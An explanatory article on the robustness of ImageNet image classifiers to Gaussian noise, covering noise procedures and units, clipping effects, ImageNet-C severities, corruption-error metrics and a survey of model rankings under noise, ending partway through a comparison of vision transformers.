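# Robustness of ImageNet Classifiers to Gaussian Noise: Accuracy, Prediction Stability and Attention Shifts

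## What happens when noise is added to a classifier's input

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns the name of a category, such as "goldfinch" or "teapot". Its robustness to Gaussian noise is the degree to which it keeps working as random variation in the pixel values grows. People have little trouble recognizing what is in a grainy photograph, but the neural networks of the 2010s were much worse at it. Since about 2016, researchers have used Gaussian noise as a simple and repeatable way to measure this gap. Besides causing mistakes, noise can make a classifier's answers unsteady and change which part of the picture an answer depends on.

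### ImageNet and the classifiers trained on it

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and most of this research uses the subset chosen for an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard in 2012: 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers usually report results on the validation images, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does. Every image has a single label, even if it shows several objects. Some classes are very similar, including 120 breeds of dog, and mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as the same error as mistaking a terrier for an unrelated object.

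A pretrained classifier is a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have already been fitted to training images and published. To study noise, researchers download the network, keep its weights fixed and change only the input. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models from a single public library. For each image, an ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 class scores, which a final step called softmax usually turns into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the highest score is the top-1 prediction, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that prediction matches the label.

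A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so the same filter can detect a pattern anywhere in the image. Pooling shrinks the result by replacing each small window of responses with its largest or average value. Batch normalisation rescales each filter's responses using a mean and variance stored during training. Noisy images have different statistics, and this mismatch lowers accuracy. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that a standard ImageNet model's accuracy under heavy noise (σ = 0.5, on the scale explained below) rises from 0.3% to 7.7% when those statistics are adapted. A vision transformer does without most of these operations. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a list of numbers,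 and passes these lists through layers that mix information between patches.

### Gaussian noise

Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph means adding an independent random number to the value of each colour channel at each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 of these numbers, all drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.1 changes about two thirds of them by less than a tenth of the full range. Because the numbers are random, repeating the process with the same photograph and σ produces a different noisy copy each time, and the classifier may give different answers for different copies.

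Small amounts of noise can make a classifier mislabel an image. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) show a photograph of a Persian cat that a network classified correctly until they added noise with a variance of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale (σ ≈ 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale). The network then classified it as a chow-chow.

Researchers use Gaussian noise partly because it resembles what some cameras produce. Dodge and Karam use it to model a cheap sensor, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, associate it with low light. Kim and colleagues also cite the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent disturbances tends towards a normal distribution. Gaussian noise is also convenient because a single parameter, σ, controls the amount, so an experimenter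 can raise it in steps and plot the results as a curve. The noise is also not chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

Gaussian noise only partly resembles the corruption in real camera images. Hendrycks and Dietterich list shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, as a separate corruption, and Kim and colleagues concede that Gaussian noise leaves out weather and sensor-specific artefacts. At high σ, Gaussian noise is better seen as a stress test than as a simulation of photography.

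### Average case and worst case

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that somebody has computed, usually from the classifier itself, in order to cause an error. It has attracted far more research than random noise, and the two are easy to confuse because both consist of adding small numbers to pixels. Write f for the classifier, x for a photograph drawn at random from natural images and y for its correct label. Corruption robustness, for Gaussian noise at level σ, is then

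Pr[ f(x + η) = y ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I),

while adversarial robustness, for a budget ε, is

Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Because η is random, corruption robustness is an average, and a classifier can fail on some noisy copies of a photograph and still score well. With δ, the classifier fails on a photograph if even one δ within distance ε causes a misclassification. For this one type of noise, corruption robustness is the noisy accuracy at σ. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it more broadly, as an average over many kinds of corruption, weighted by how often each occurs in the world.

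A deliberate search can find a misclassified image much closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to an ImageNet photograph of a panda. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 from the original, measured as Euclidean distance over all pixel values, and the network classified only 0.1% of such copies as a miniature poodle. A deliberate search found an image with that same wrong label at a distance of 0.189, more than 160 times closer. A less restricted search found an image with some other wrong label at 0.024.

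Suppose that the boundary between "panda" and "miniature poodle" is flat and lies at distance d from the photograph. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can push the image across. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The chance of crossing is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and if μ is the observed error rate, then d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). An error rate of 0.1% at σ = 0.08 gives a distance of about 0.25, not far from the 0.189 found by the search. The rest of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, so it can't change the class. Its length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, which is why noisy copies lie so far from the photograph yet mostly keep their class.

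Real boundaries are not flat, but treating them as flat worked for most of the test images that Ford and colleagues tried. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the theory relating random to adversarial noise from linear to nonlinear classifiers. The flat approximation also explains why *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that clean images kept their class remarkably well under Gaussian noise, even though adversarial images existed close by. The networks it tested included OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier. Good results under noise are therefore not evidence that a classifier is safe from attack, though Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier that makes errors under noise will also have adversarial errors nearby.

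### One photograph under rising noise

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier is given a photograph of a red fox in front of a stone wall. It labels the clean image "red fox", and a saliency map, a heat map that scores regions by their estimated importance to a class score, highlights the fox's face. At σ = 0.05, the classifier still labels 97 of 100 noisy copies "red fox", and the map hardly changes. At σ = 0.2, it labels only 60 "red fox" and the rest "kit fox" or "coyote", and the highlighted area spreads to the tail. At σ = 0.5, it labels almost none correctly, and the brightest part of the map is on the wall.

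Adding noise to a classifier's input can reduce its accuracy, make its predictions unstable and cause an attention shift. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus noisy accuracy over a set of images. The flip probability measures instability as the probability that the predicted class differs between a clean image and a noisy copy, whether or not either prediction is correct. An attention shift is a change in the image regions on which the prediction depends; the term does not refer to the attention layers of vision transformers. Saliency maps only estimate these regions, and noise can disturb the estimate as well, so a map change does not by itself establish an attention shift.

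Studies have run parts of this procedure on real photographs. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) took a picture of a goldfinch, drew 100 noisy copies at each of several increasing noise levels, and counted the classes that VGG-16, a convolutional network, assigned to them. The count for "goldfinch" fell as the noise grew, but much more slowly than the count for "indigo bunting" did when they started from an adversarial copy of the same picture that the network classified as an indigo bunting. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), a study of classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, includes maps for a handful of selected images. Most of the maps stayed on the key features at σ = 0.05 to 0.10 and began to shift at 0.15, and accuracy fell more noticeably between 0.15 and 0.20.

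In that study, the maps and accuracy got worse together, but either can get worse without the other, so measuring one is not enough to infer the other.

When noise changes a classifier's prediction, a right answer becomes wrong, a wrong answer becomes right, or one wrong answer replaces another. The flip probability is the share of images in all three groups, while the accuracy drop is the share in the right-to-wrong group minus the share in the wrong-to-right group. The flip probability is therefore never smaller than the accuracy drop, and it can be much larger. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (Rodner, Simon et al., 2016) shows this with mirroring and rotation instead of noise. Mirroring bird photographs left to right changed AlexNet's answer on 14.05% of them but left its accuracy at 62.56%, because as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Rotating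 the photographs by 90 degrees changed 60.60% of the answers and lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The change in accuracy therefore reflected none of the instability under mirroring and about half of it under rotation.

The predicted class can also change while the map still highlights the same region. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a widely used mapping method, gives an example with an image of a dog and a cat. An adversarial perturbation made VGG-16 predict "airliner" with a score above 0.9999 and reduced the score for "boxer", the dog's breed, from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. This result may not carry over to the fox, because the perturbation was adversarial rather than random and the map explained the old class, "boxer", rather than the newly predicted one. The class whose score a map explains is its target class, and a map with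 "airliner" as the target class might have looked quite different.

Conversely, the predicted class can stay the same while the attention map shifts, because a top-1 prediction records only which class scores highest. If the fox's face and its tail would each be enough for "red fox", noise that obscures the face can leave the prediction unchanged while the score comes to depend on the tail. Counting changed predictions would not reveal this shift. It matters in practice when the new region is background, because the prediction is then correct for a reason that may not hold in another photograph.

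### How the question arose

In the mid-2010s, research on classifier robustness mostly dealt with adversarial examples. Dodge and Karam objected that such carefully chosen noise is unlikely in practice, whereas poor sensors, bad focus and compression are common. They tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten per class, under five kinds of distortion. Compression and low contrast did little harm until they became severe, but blur and noise greatly reduced accuracy. At a noise standard deviation of 90 on the 0 to 255 scale (σ of about 0.35), average accuracy was below 20% on images that people could still recognise easily. In the same year, Rodner and colleagues measured label changes separately from accuracy, using networks fine-tuned to classify birds, flowers and pets.

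*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) tested people and networks on the same degraded images. Geirhos (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, covered twelve kinds of degradation and about 83,000 human trials, and found that people were more robust on nearly all of them. Training a network on one distortion made it outperform people on that distortion but helped very little on others, even when the two looked similar. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform white noise, and vice versa.

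Before 2019, each research group used its own distortions and images, which made results hard to compare and easy to cherry-pick. Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed this in 2019 with two fixed benchmarks: ImageNet-C, which measures accuracy on corrupted images, and ImageNet-P, which measures how stable predictions are when an image changes slightly. Neither includes a score for saliency maps.

Kim and colleagues tested newer networks on images with added Gaussian noise, drawing σ between 0.2 and 0.44. This range includes the level at which the networks of 2016 averaged under 20% accuracy. The top-1 accuracy of a large vision transformer fell from 85.84% to 76.62%, while that of a tiny one, working on images of 384 by 384 pixels, fell from 78.42% to 30.50%.

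## Adding Gaussian noise at a known amplitude

To interpret a noise level such as σ = 0.1, the reader also needs to know the scale of the pixel values, where in the processing the noise is added and what happens to the pixels afterwards. Published studies differ on all three, and some omit one.

### The procedure

For one photograph and a network with 224-pixel input, a typical test has ten steps:

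1. Load the file and decode it into red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255.
2. Resize the photograph, for example until its shorter side measures 256 pixels.
3. Crop the central square of 224 by 224 pixels.
4. Divide by 255, so that all values lie between 0 and 1.
5. Draw the noise, 150,528 random numbers at level σ.
6. Add one of them to each channel of each pixel.
7. Clip the result: set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
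8. Optionally, round to the nearest of the 256 values that an 8-bit image file can hold.
9. Normalise: subtract a fixed mean from each channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation.
10. Run the classifier and record its class scores.

The clean image goes through the same steps without 5 and 6, so that the noise is the only difference between the two inputs.

*ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a network design inspired by Conway's Game of Life, gives steps 4 to 9 as formulas. In step 8, it rounds each clipped value v down to a whole grey level, ⌊255v⌋/255, which darkens the noisy copy by about half a grey level (0.002) on average. Rounding to the nearest level avoids that shift. With either method, the effect of rounding is tiny compared with the noise, whose standard deviation in that paper is at least 0.08.

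### Changing the order of the steps

Noise that enters before the resize is weaker by the time it reaches the classifier. Shrinking an image with a proper smoothing filter averages neighbouring pixels, and independent random numbers partly cancel when averaged. Kim and colleagues calculate that shrinking by a factor s leaves about 1/s² of the noise variance per pixel. Going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves 0.34 of it, so a σ of 0.1 becomes about 0.058. ImageNet photographs also come in many sizes, so noise of one nominal σ, added to the original files, would reach the classifier at a different strength for each photograph. (A resize that merely picks out single pixels, without averaging, leaves σ as it was.)

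They use the calculation to help explain why networks with smaller input did better under noise, but it applies only to noise added before the resize. They do not state in their description of the experimental set-up whether they added noise before or after resizing.

Cropping discards pixels without changing the rest, so Gaussian noise has the same statistics whether it is added just before or just after the crop.

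Adding noise after normalisation is a bigger change because the unit is different. Networks trained on ImageNet commonly use channel standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in normalised units is equivalent to only about 0.023 on the 0 to 1 scale. The constants also vary between networks. Kim and colleagues list 0.5 for one common convention and about 0.27 for CLIP, a family of networks trained on images with captions, so the same noise would have a pixel-scale σ of 0.05 for the first and about 0.027 for the second. An experimenter who works in normalised units must also move the clipping limits, which for the red channel are −2.12 and 2.25 under the usual ImageNet constants.

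Normalising after the noise raises no such problem, since it rescales picture and noise together and leaves their ratio alone.

### One noise level in several units

Papers quote noise as a standard deviation, a variance, a signal-to-noise ratio or a distance. All of these follow from σ. For σ = 0.1:

- **Grey levels.** 0.1 × 255 = 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.
- **Variance.** 0.1² = 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 25.5² ≈ 650 on the 0 to 255 scale. Variances on the two scales differ by a factor of 65,025, so a variance quoted without its scale can mislead badly.
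- **PSNR.** The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error, in decibels. Before clipping, the mean squared error is σ², which gives 10 log₁₀(1/0.01) = 20 dB. Doubling σ lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.
- **Euclidean length.** The expected squared length of the noise is the number of values times σ², or 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 1,505. Its square root is about 38.8.
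- **Normalised units.** 0.1/0.229 ≈ 0.44 for the red channel.

The length of the noise vector hardly varies from one draw to the next. Its standard deviation is about σ/√2, or 0.07, so almost every noisy copy lies between 38.6 and 39.0 from the clean image before clipping. The length increases with image size, and at 384 by 384 pixels the same σ gives a length of 66.5. Per-pixel noise levels are therefore easier to compare than distances across networks with different input sizes.

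### What clipping does to the noise

Pixel values are clipped to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When noise is added to black pixels, about half of the results are negative, and clipping sets them back to 0. This raises the average from 0 to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, and reduces the standard deviation from σ to about 0.58σ. For white pixels, clipping lowers the average to about 0.4σ below 1 and reduces the standard deviation by the same amount.

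The table gives the calculated mean and standard deviation of a pixel after clipping, for noise with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.38 (the highest Gaussian noise level in ImageNet-C).

| Clean value | Mean at σ = 0.1 | Standard deviation at σ = 0.1 | Mean at σ = 0.38 | Standard deviation at σ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.040 | 0.058 | 0.151 | 0.220 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.206 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.317 |
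| 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.087 | 0.794 | 0.251 |
| 1 (white) | 0.960 | 0.058 | 0.849 | 0.220 |

At σ = 0.1, clipping matters only in the darkest and brightest parts of a photograph. At σ = 0.38, it affects every brightness level, and about 19% of mid-grey values end up pure black or pure white. The average difference between black and white also shrinks from 1 to about 0.70. Images at this noise level therefore also have lower contrast, which could cause part of a classifier's accuracy drop.

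Clipping also makes the actual noise grow more slowly than σ. *ConwayNet* goes up to σ = 1.20, where clipping turns roughly two thirds of mid-grey values pure black or white. Between σ = 0.90 and σ = 1.20, the standard deviation of a clipped mid-grey pixel rises only from 0.42 to 0.44. If accuracy levels off in this range, it may be because the noise has barely increased. Reporting the PSNR after clipping alongside the nominal σ would show how much the noise actually increases.

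### Published noise levels

ImageNet-C has five levels of Gaussian noise, called severities. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes a version of the benchmark's released code, adapted mainly to handle different image sizes. For full-size images, this version uses σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, and its noise function performs steps 4 to 7 above before multiplying by 255. *ConwayNet* bases its noise on ImageNet-C and uses the same five values plus four higher ones.

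The code uses less noise for small images. Severity 5 is σ = 0.18 for images of 64 by 64 pixels and 0.10 for images of 32 by 32 or smaller, so "Gaussian noise, severity 5" refers to a quite different amplitude on a small-image version of the benchmark.

Kim and colleagues added noise with GaussNoise, a function from the image-alteration library Albumentations that draws σ from a given range. For their ImageNet tests they used a range of 0.2 to 0.44, twice their default of 0.1 to 0.22. The resulting accuracy is an average over many noise levels, so it cannot be placed at a single point on a curve of accuracy against σ.

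*Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to compare methods of drawing saliency maps. It reports variances of 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.01, labelled low, medium and high. These variances make sense only on the 0 to 1 scale, where they correspond to σ of about 0.022, 0.077 and 0.1.

| Recipe | Published as | σ on the 0 to 1 scale | Grey levels out of 255 | PSNR before clipping (dB) |
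|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, full-size images | Standard deviation | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 20, 31, 46, 66, 97 | 21.9 to 8.4 |
| ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, 64-pixel images | Standard deviation | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 | 10, 20, 31, 38, 46 | 28.0 to 14.9 |
| ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, images of 32 pixels or less | Standard deviation | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 10, 15, 20, 23, 26 | 28.0 to 20.0 |
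| *ConwayNet*, levels beyond ImageNet-C | Standard deviation | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 1.20 | 128, 179, 230, 306 | 6.0 to −1.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, default | Range of standard deviations | 0.1 to 0.22 | 26 to 56 | 20.0 to 13.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, ImageNet | Range of standard deviations | 0.2 to 0.44 | 51 to 112 | 14.0 to 7.1 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Variance | 0.022, 0.077, 0.100 | 6, 20, 26 | 33.0 to 20.0 |

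Studies use words like "high" for different amounts of noise. The "high" noise of Sarkar and colleagues falls between the first and second of ImageNet-C's five severities, and it is half as strong as the weakest noise that Kim and colleagues applied to ImageNet. If a saliency map is stable under Sarkar and colleagues' "high" noise, we can't infer that it would be stable at the noise levels where Kim and colleagues measured accuracy.

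The default settings of ready-made functions also affect the noise. In the current Albumentations documentation, GaussNoise alters an image with a probability of 0.5 by default, so a test that keeps this setting would leave about half of its images clean. Kim and colleagues set the probability to 1. By default, the function also adds the same random number to all three channels of a pixel, which produces grey speckles instead of coloured ones. The σ of each channel is the same in both cases, but the effect on a network may differ. A filter that sums the three channels receives noise with a standard deviation of 3σ from grey speckles and √3σ from independent noise, while a filter that subtracts one channel from another receives none from grey speckles. Kim and colleagues leave the channel setting at its default and do not name the version of the library, so the type of noise they used is uncertain.

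An older Albumentations interface for the same function took a variance instead of a standard deviation. Its example for 8-bit images uses variances of 50 to 100, which correspond to a σ of only about 0.028 to 0.039 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Noise settings written for one version therefore need to be converted before they are used in the other.

### Seeds, repeated draws and stored test sets

Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed with the same software gives the same noise. If the seed is set only once at the start of a run, changing the order of the images changes the noise each one receives. Computing a separate seed for each image from its file name or number is safer. Reusing one seed for every image would be a mistake because they would all get the same noise pattern.

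An experimenter comparing networks should give them the same noisy copies, so that no network gets easier noise by chance. For a curve over several noise levels, the experimenter can draw one set of numbers z with standard deviation 1 for each copy and add σz at every level, so that the noise pattern stays fixed and only its amplitude changes.

The number of noise draws a test needs depends on what it measures. Over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one draw per image is usually enough for accuracy, because the randomness of the noise contributes a standard error of at most 0.22 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the number Sarkar and colleagues took from ImageNet, the maximum is 1.6 points. For a single photograph, one draw is almost useless for estimating how often the label changes, and even 100 draws leave a standard error of up to 5 points.

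Hendrycks and Dietterich built each noise sequence in ImageNet-P from one clean image followed by noisy copies of that image, each with a separate draw of noise, for more than 30 frames in all. In most of the benchmark's other sequences, such as rotation, each frame alters the one before it. Noise added this way would accumulate, and after 30 additions σ would be about 5.5 times its value after one.

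Instead of drawing fresh noise, researchers can use a stored test set. The ImageNet-C instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms from the code repository, strongly recommend using the published image files rather than computing noise in memory, so that every group evaluates on identical images. The source code of TorchUncertainty, a library that can load the benchmark, contains links to fixed archives and a checksum for each, which a program can use to detect an altered or damaged download.

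Stored files have drawbacks too. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved theirs as lightly compressed JPEGs, and they acknowledge that this slightly corrupts the images a second time. Compression may also remove some of the finest noise, so a fresh copy at σ = 0.08 is not quite equivalent to a stored one at severity 1. Anyone who wants σ = 0.05 or ten noise draws per image has to generate the noise themselves. Enlarging the stored 224-pixel images for a network with 384-pixel input also means that neighbouring noise values are no longer independent.

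TensorFlow offers a third option, a program that regenerates the corrupted images from the original ImageNet files with fixed randomness. According to its release notes, version 3.1.0 corrected the order of cropping and resizing, as well as the file encoding. Results from before and after that version may therefore differ even though the dataset has the same name, so a report should give the version.

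### How noise from real cameras differs

Shot noise is the random variation in the number of photons a sensor counts. It follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so bright areas vary more in absolute terms. The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the light. *RPG-VST* (2026), a denoising study, describes the combination as Poisson–Gaussian and contrasts it with the constant-variance Gaussian noise that most denoising methods are trained on. In the simplest version, the variance at brightness x is ax + b, where a sets the shot noise and b the read noise.

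Shot noise in ImageNet-C, unlike Gaussian noise, depends on pixel brightness. For a pixel value x, the code draws a Poisson count with mean cx and divides it by c, so the standard deviation is √(x/c) before clipping. At severity 1, where c is 60, this is 0.129 for white, 0.091 for mid-grey and 0 for black. Gaussian noise at severity 1 has a standard deviation of 0.08 at every brightness before clipping, which reduces it near black and white.

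*Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (2026) notes that a and b vary considerably between cameras and settings. *SNIC* (2025), which creates artificial noisy photographs from calibrated cameras, found that a Gaussian model of read noise was inadequate for some sensors. For those sensors, it captured the noise directly in dark frames, which are exposures taken without light.

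All of this applies to RAW data, the sensor's readings before the camera turns them into an ordinary picture. ImageNet contains ordinary pictures, and the conversion changes the noise. One step raises the brightness x to a power of about 1/2.2, which brightens the shadows and magnifies the noise in them. For pure shot noise, the standard deviation is proportional to x^0.5 before this step and to about x^(−0.05) after it, so it becomes nearly independent of brightness. Constant Gaussian noise is therefore less unrealistic for finished pictures than for RAW data. However, read noise and further processing make the noise vary more with brightness.

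The conversion also correlates the errors of neighbouring pixels. Most sensors record only one colour at each position, and the camera fills in the other two from nearby positions, then often smooths and compresses the result. *GALOSH* (2026), another noise-removal study, found that the noise in finished pictures was correlated between pixels and varied with brightness. As a result, older methods that assume independent noise failed, as did their estimates of σ. Correlation probably matters for classifiers too, because averaging over a small window removes much less of the noise when neighbouring errors are similar.

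Tests of classifiers have so far addressed this only indirectly. *HOLE* (2025) compared Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 with simulated shot noise on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 89.5% to 63.0% under Gaussian noise and to 10.0%, the level of guessing, under shot noise. A vision transformer lost only 4.5 and 6.5 percentage points, respectively. The ResNet-50 result suggests that a classifier with moderate accuracy under Gaussian noise can still fail under another kind of noise, but the noise specification doesn't give the strength of the shot noise, which may have been much heavier.

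*RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces a benchmark that adds simulated sensor noise and other faults to RAW data, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly altered finished images. However, it tests object detection and segmentation, not classification. Neither study tests an ImageNet classifier on noise from a real sensor, and a classifier's accuracy at a given σ can't yet be used to predict its accuracy on images from a particular camera in poor light.

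## Measuring the loss of accuracy

The basic way to record a classifier's accuracy under noise is to plot A(σ), the share of test images it labels correctly, against the noise level σ. A(0) is the clean accuracy, and A(0.2) is the noisy accuracy at σ = 0.2.

### The accuracy curve

To draw the curve, an experimenter runs the same images through the classifier at σ = 0 and at several higher noise levels, then plots the accuracy at each level. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls towards 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 equally common classes.

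The choice of noise levels matters because most of the accuracy loss may happen within a narrow range. The five severities of ImageNet-C run from σ = 0.08 to 0.38, each about 1.5 times the one before. They are therefore closer together at the low end, and an average over them gives more weight to light noise than an average over evenly spaced levels would. Testing one or two more levels between 0 and 0.08, where ImageNet-C has none, would show whether a classifier starts losing accuracy as soon as any noise is added or only above some level.

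Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, treat the drop in accuracy as a phase transition, like a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. They tested EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks of different sizes, and report that performance falls from good to almost none around a critical noise level. They say this level can be located very accurately for each model. The width of the transition followed a power law in model size. They had hoped to show that other architectures obey the same law, but lacked the computing power to test enough of them.

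Their critical levels can't be applied to other studies because their procedure fades the photograph as it adds noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the photograph keeps only 80% of its contrast, so the ratio of noise to photograph is 0.75. Under the ordinary procedure, the photograph keeps its full contrast until pixel values are clipped.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Tables have room for only one or two numbers per model, so papers summarise the curve. In the formulas below, E is the error rate (1 minus accuracy), E₀ is the error rate on clean images, and the sums run over the five severity levels of ImageNet-C.

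| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy accuracy | A(σ) | Correct answers under noise, whatever the clean accuracy |
| Accuracy drop | A(0) − A(σ) | Losing few percentage points |
| Share of accuracy retained | A(σ) / A(0) | Losing a small fraction of the clean accuracy |
| Corruption error (CE) | ΣE / ΣE of AlexNet | Few errors over five noise levels |
| Relative CE | Σ(E − E₀) / Σ(E − E₀) of AlexNet | Losing few percentage points over five noise levels |
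| Rank difference | Rank under noise − rank on clean images | Overtaking other models (negative is better) |

The accuracy drop and the share retained are easy to misread without the clean accuracy beside them. A program that ignores the picture and guesses has an accuracy of 0.1% with or without noise, so its drop is zero and it retains 100%. A classifier also can't lose more points than it had, so comparing drops under heavy noise favours weak classifiers.

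Noisy accuracy is the most relevant measure when choosing a classifier to use at a known noise level. The other measures help determine whether a network resists noise or merely started with higher accuracy on clean images, but they can lead to different conclusions, as the 2019 results show.

### Corruption error and the networks of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced CE so that they could average over 15 kinds of corruption, some much harder than others. To put the corruptions on one scale, they divide a network's error on each by the error of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They remark that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong. For Gaussian noise alone, the division does not change the ranking of the models. AlexNet's mean error over the five severities was 88.6%, so the CE of any other network is its mean error in percent divided by 0.886,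 and a network that got everything wrong would have a CE of 113.

ResNet-50, still a common point of reference, had a CE of 80 (AlexNet's is 100 by definition). AlexNet's mean error under noise was 88.6%, so ResNet-50's was 0.80 × 88.6 ≈ 70.9%. ResNet-50's clean error was 23.9%, so its accuracy fell by 47.0 points. AlexNet's clean error was 43.5%, so its accuracy fell by 45.1 points. The relative CE is therefore 47.0 / 45.1, or 104 when expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50 made fewer errors under noise than AlexNet did, but lost slightly more accuracy relative to its performance on clean images.

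The same arithmetic works for the other networks in the 2019 results. The table gives published values for clean accuracy, CE and relative CE. The remaining columns are calculated from them and may be off by about half a point, because the published CEs are whole numbers.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | CE | Mean noisy accuracy (%) | Points lost | Relative CE | Share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
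| AlexNet | 56.5 | 100 | 11.4 | 45.1 | 100 | 20 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2 | 107 | 5.2 | 53.0 | 118 | 9 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 97 | 14.1 | 54.9 | 122 | 20 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 89 | 21.1 | 51.3 | 114 | 29 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 82 | 27.3 | 46.9 | 104 | 37 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 87 | 22.9 | 46.9 | 104 | 33 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 80 | 29.1 | 47.0 | 104 | 38 |

No network in the table has a relative CE below AlexNet's. ResNet-50's relative CE averaged 105 over all 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. On this view, the newer networks did better on noisy images only because they did better on all images.

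The last column shows that ResNet-50 retained 38% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet 20%. VGG-11 retained the same share as AlexNet, although its relative CE of 122 makes it look much more fragile. Relative CE measures the loss in percentage points, and AlexNet started with an accuracy of only 56.5%, so it had little left to lose at the heavier noise levels.

Measuring the loss as a share of correct answers doesn't obviously favor the better network. The photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly and AlexNet doesn't are presumably harder, and if noise spoils hard photographs first, ResNet-50 should have lost a larger share of its correct answers. The 2019 figures therefore support only the claim that ResNet-50 was no better than AlexNet at keeping its accuracy as counted in percentage points. Some networks of the time had improved even by that count. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of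 ResNet-50, had a relative CE of 80.1 averaged over all corruptions.

### The survey of 1,174 models

Kim and colleagues measured the top-1 accuracy of all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public collection of image classifiers, on ImageNet without noise and with Gaussian noise alone. Their study is listed in the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each noisy accuracy is roughly an average over σ from 0.2 to 0.44.

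They then ranked the models by clean accuracy and by noisy accuracy, and subtracted the first rank from the second. A model that moves from 50th to 20th place has a rank difference of −30. To find which features help, they compared pairs of models that differ in one feature, such as the patch size of a vision transformer. Larger patches (or larger filters in the first layer), lower input resolution, average pooling instead of max pooling, and ordinary supervised training instead of CLIP-family training were associated with better rank differences. They supported these findings with theorems and with further experiments on pooling and normalisation. The ImageNet models in the main comparisons are all vision transformers, and the supplementary material lists all the models.

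The argument for using ranks starts from a straight line. Suppose that model i has clean accuracy pᵢ and loses accuracy at a constant rate ρᵢ as the noise τ grows:

Aᵢ(τ) ≈ pᵢ − ρᵢτ.

If model j is more accurate on clean images but loses accuracy faster, the two lines cross at

τ* = (pᵢ − pⱼ) / (ρᵢ − ρⱼ).

Beyond τ*, model i ranks above model j. Apart from pairs too close to rank, a model's rank difference is the number of models that have overtaken it minus the number it has overtaken. Kim and colleagues like this measure because it depends only on the order of the accuracies, and because a model gains places only by declining more slowly than the models it overtakes. They add that the absolute value doesn't measure robustness and should be used only to compare models.

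The ViT-B vision transformers are a good test because some versions differ in little besides patch size or resolution. The first three in the table were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. The other two were trained only on those 1,000.

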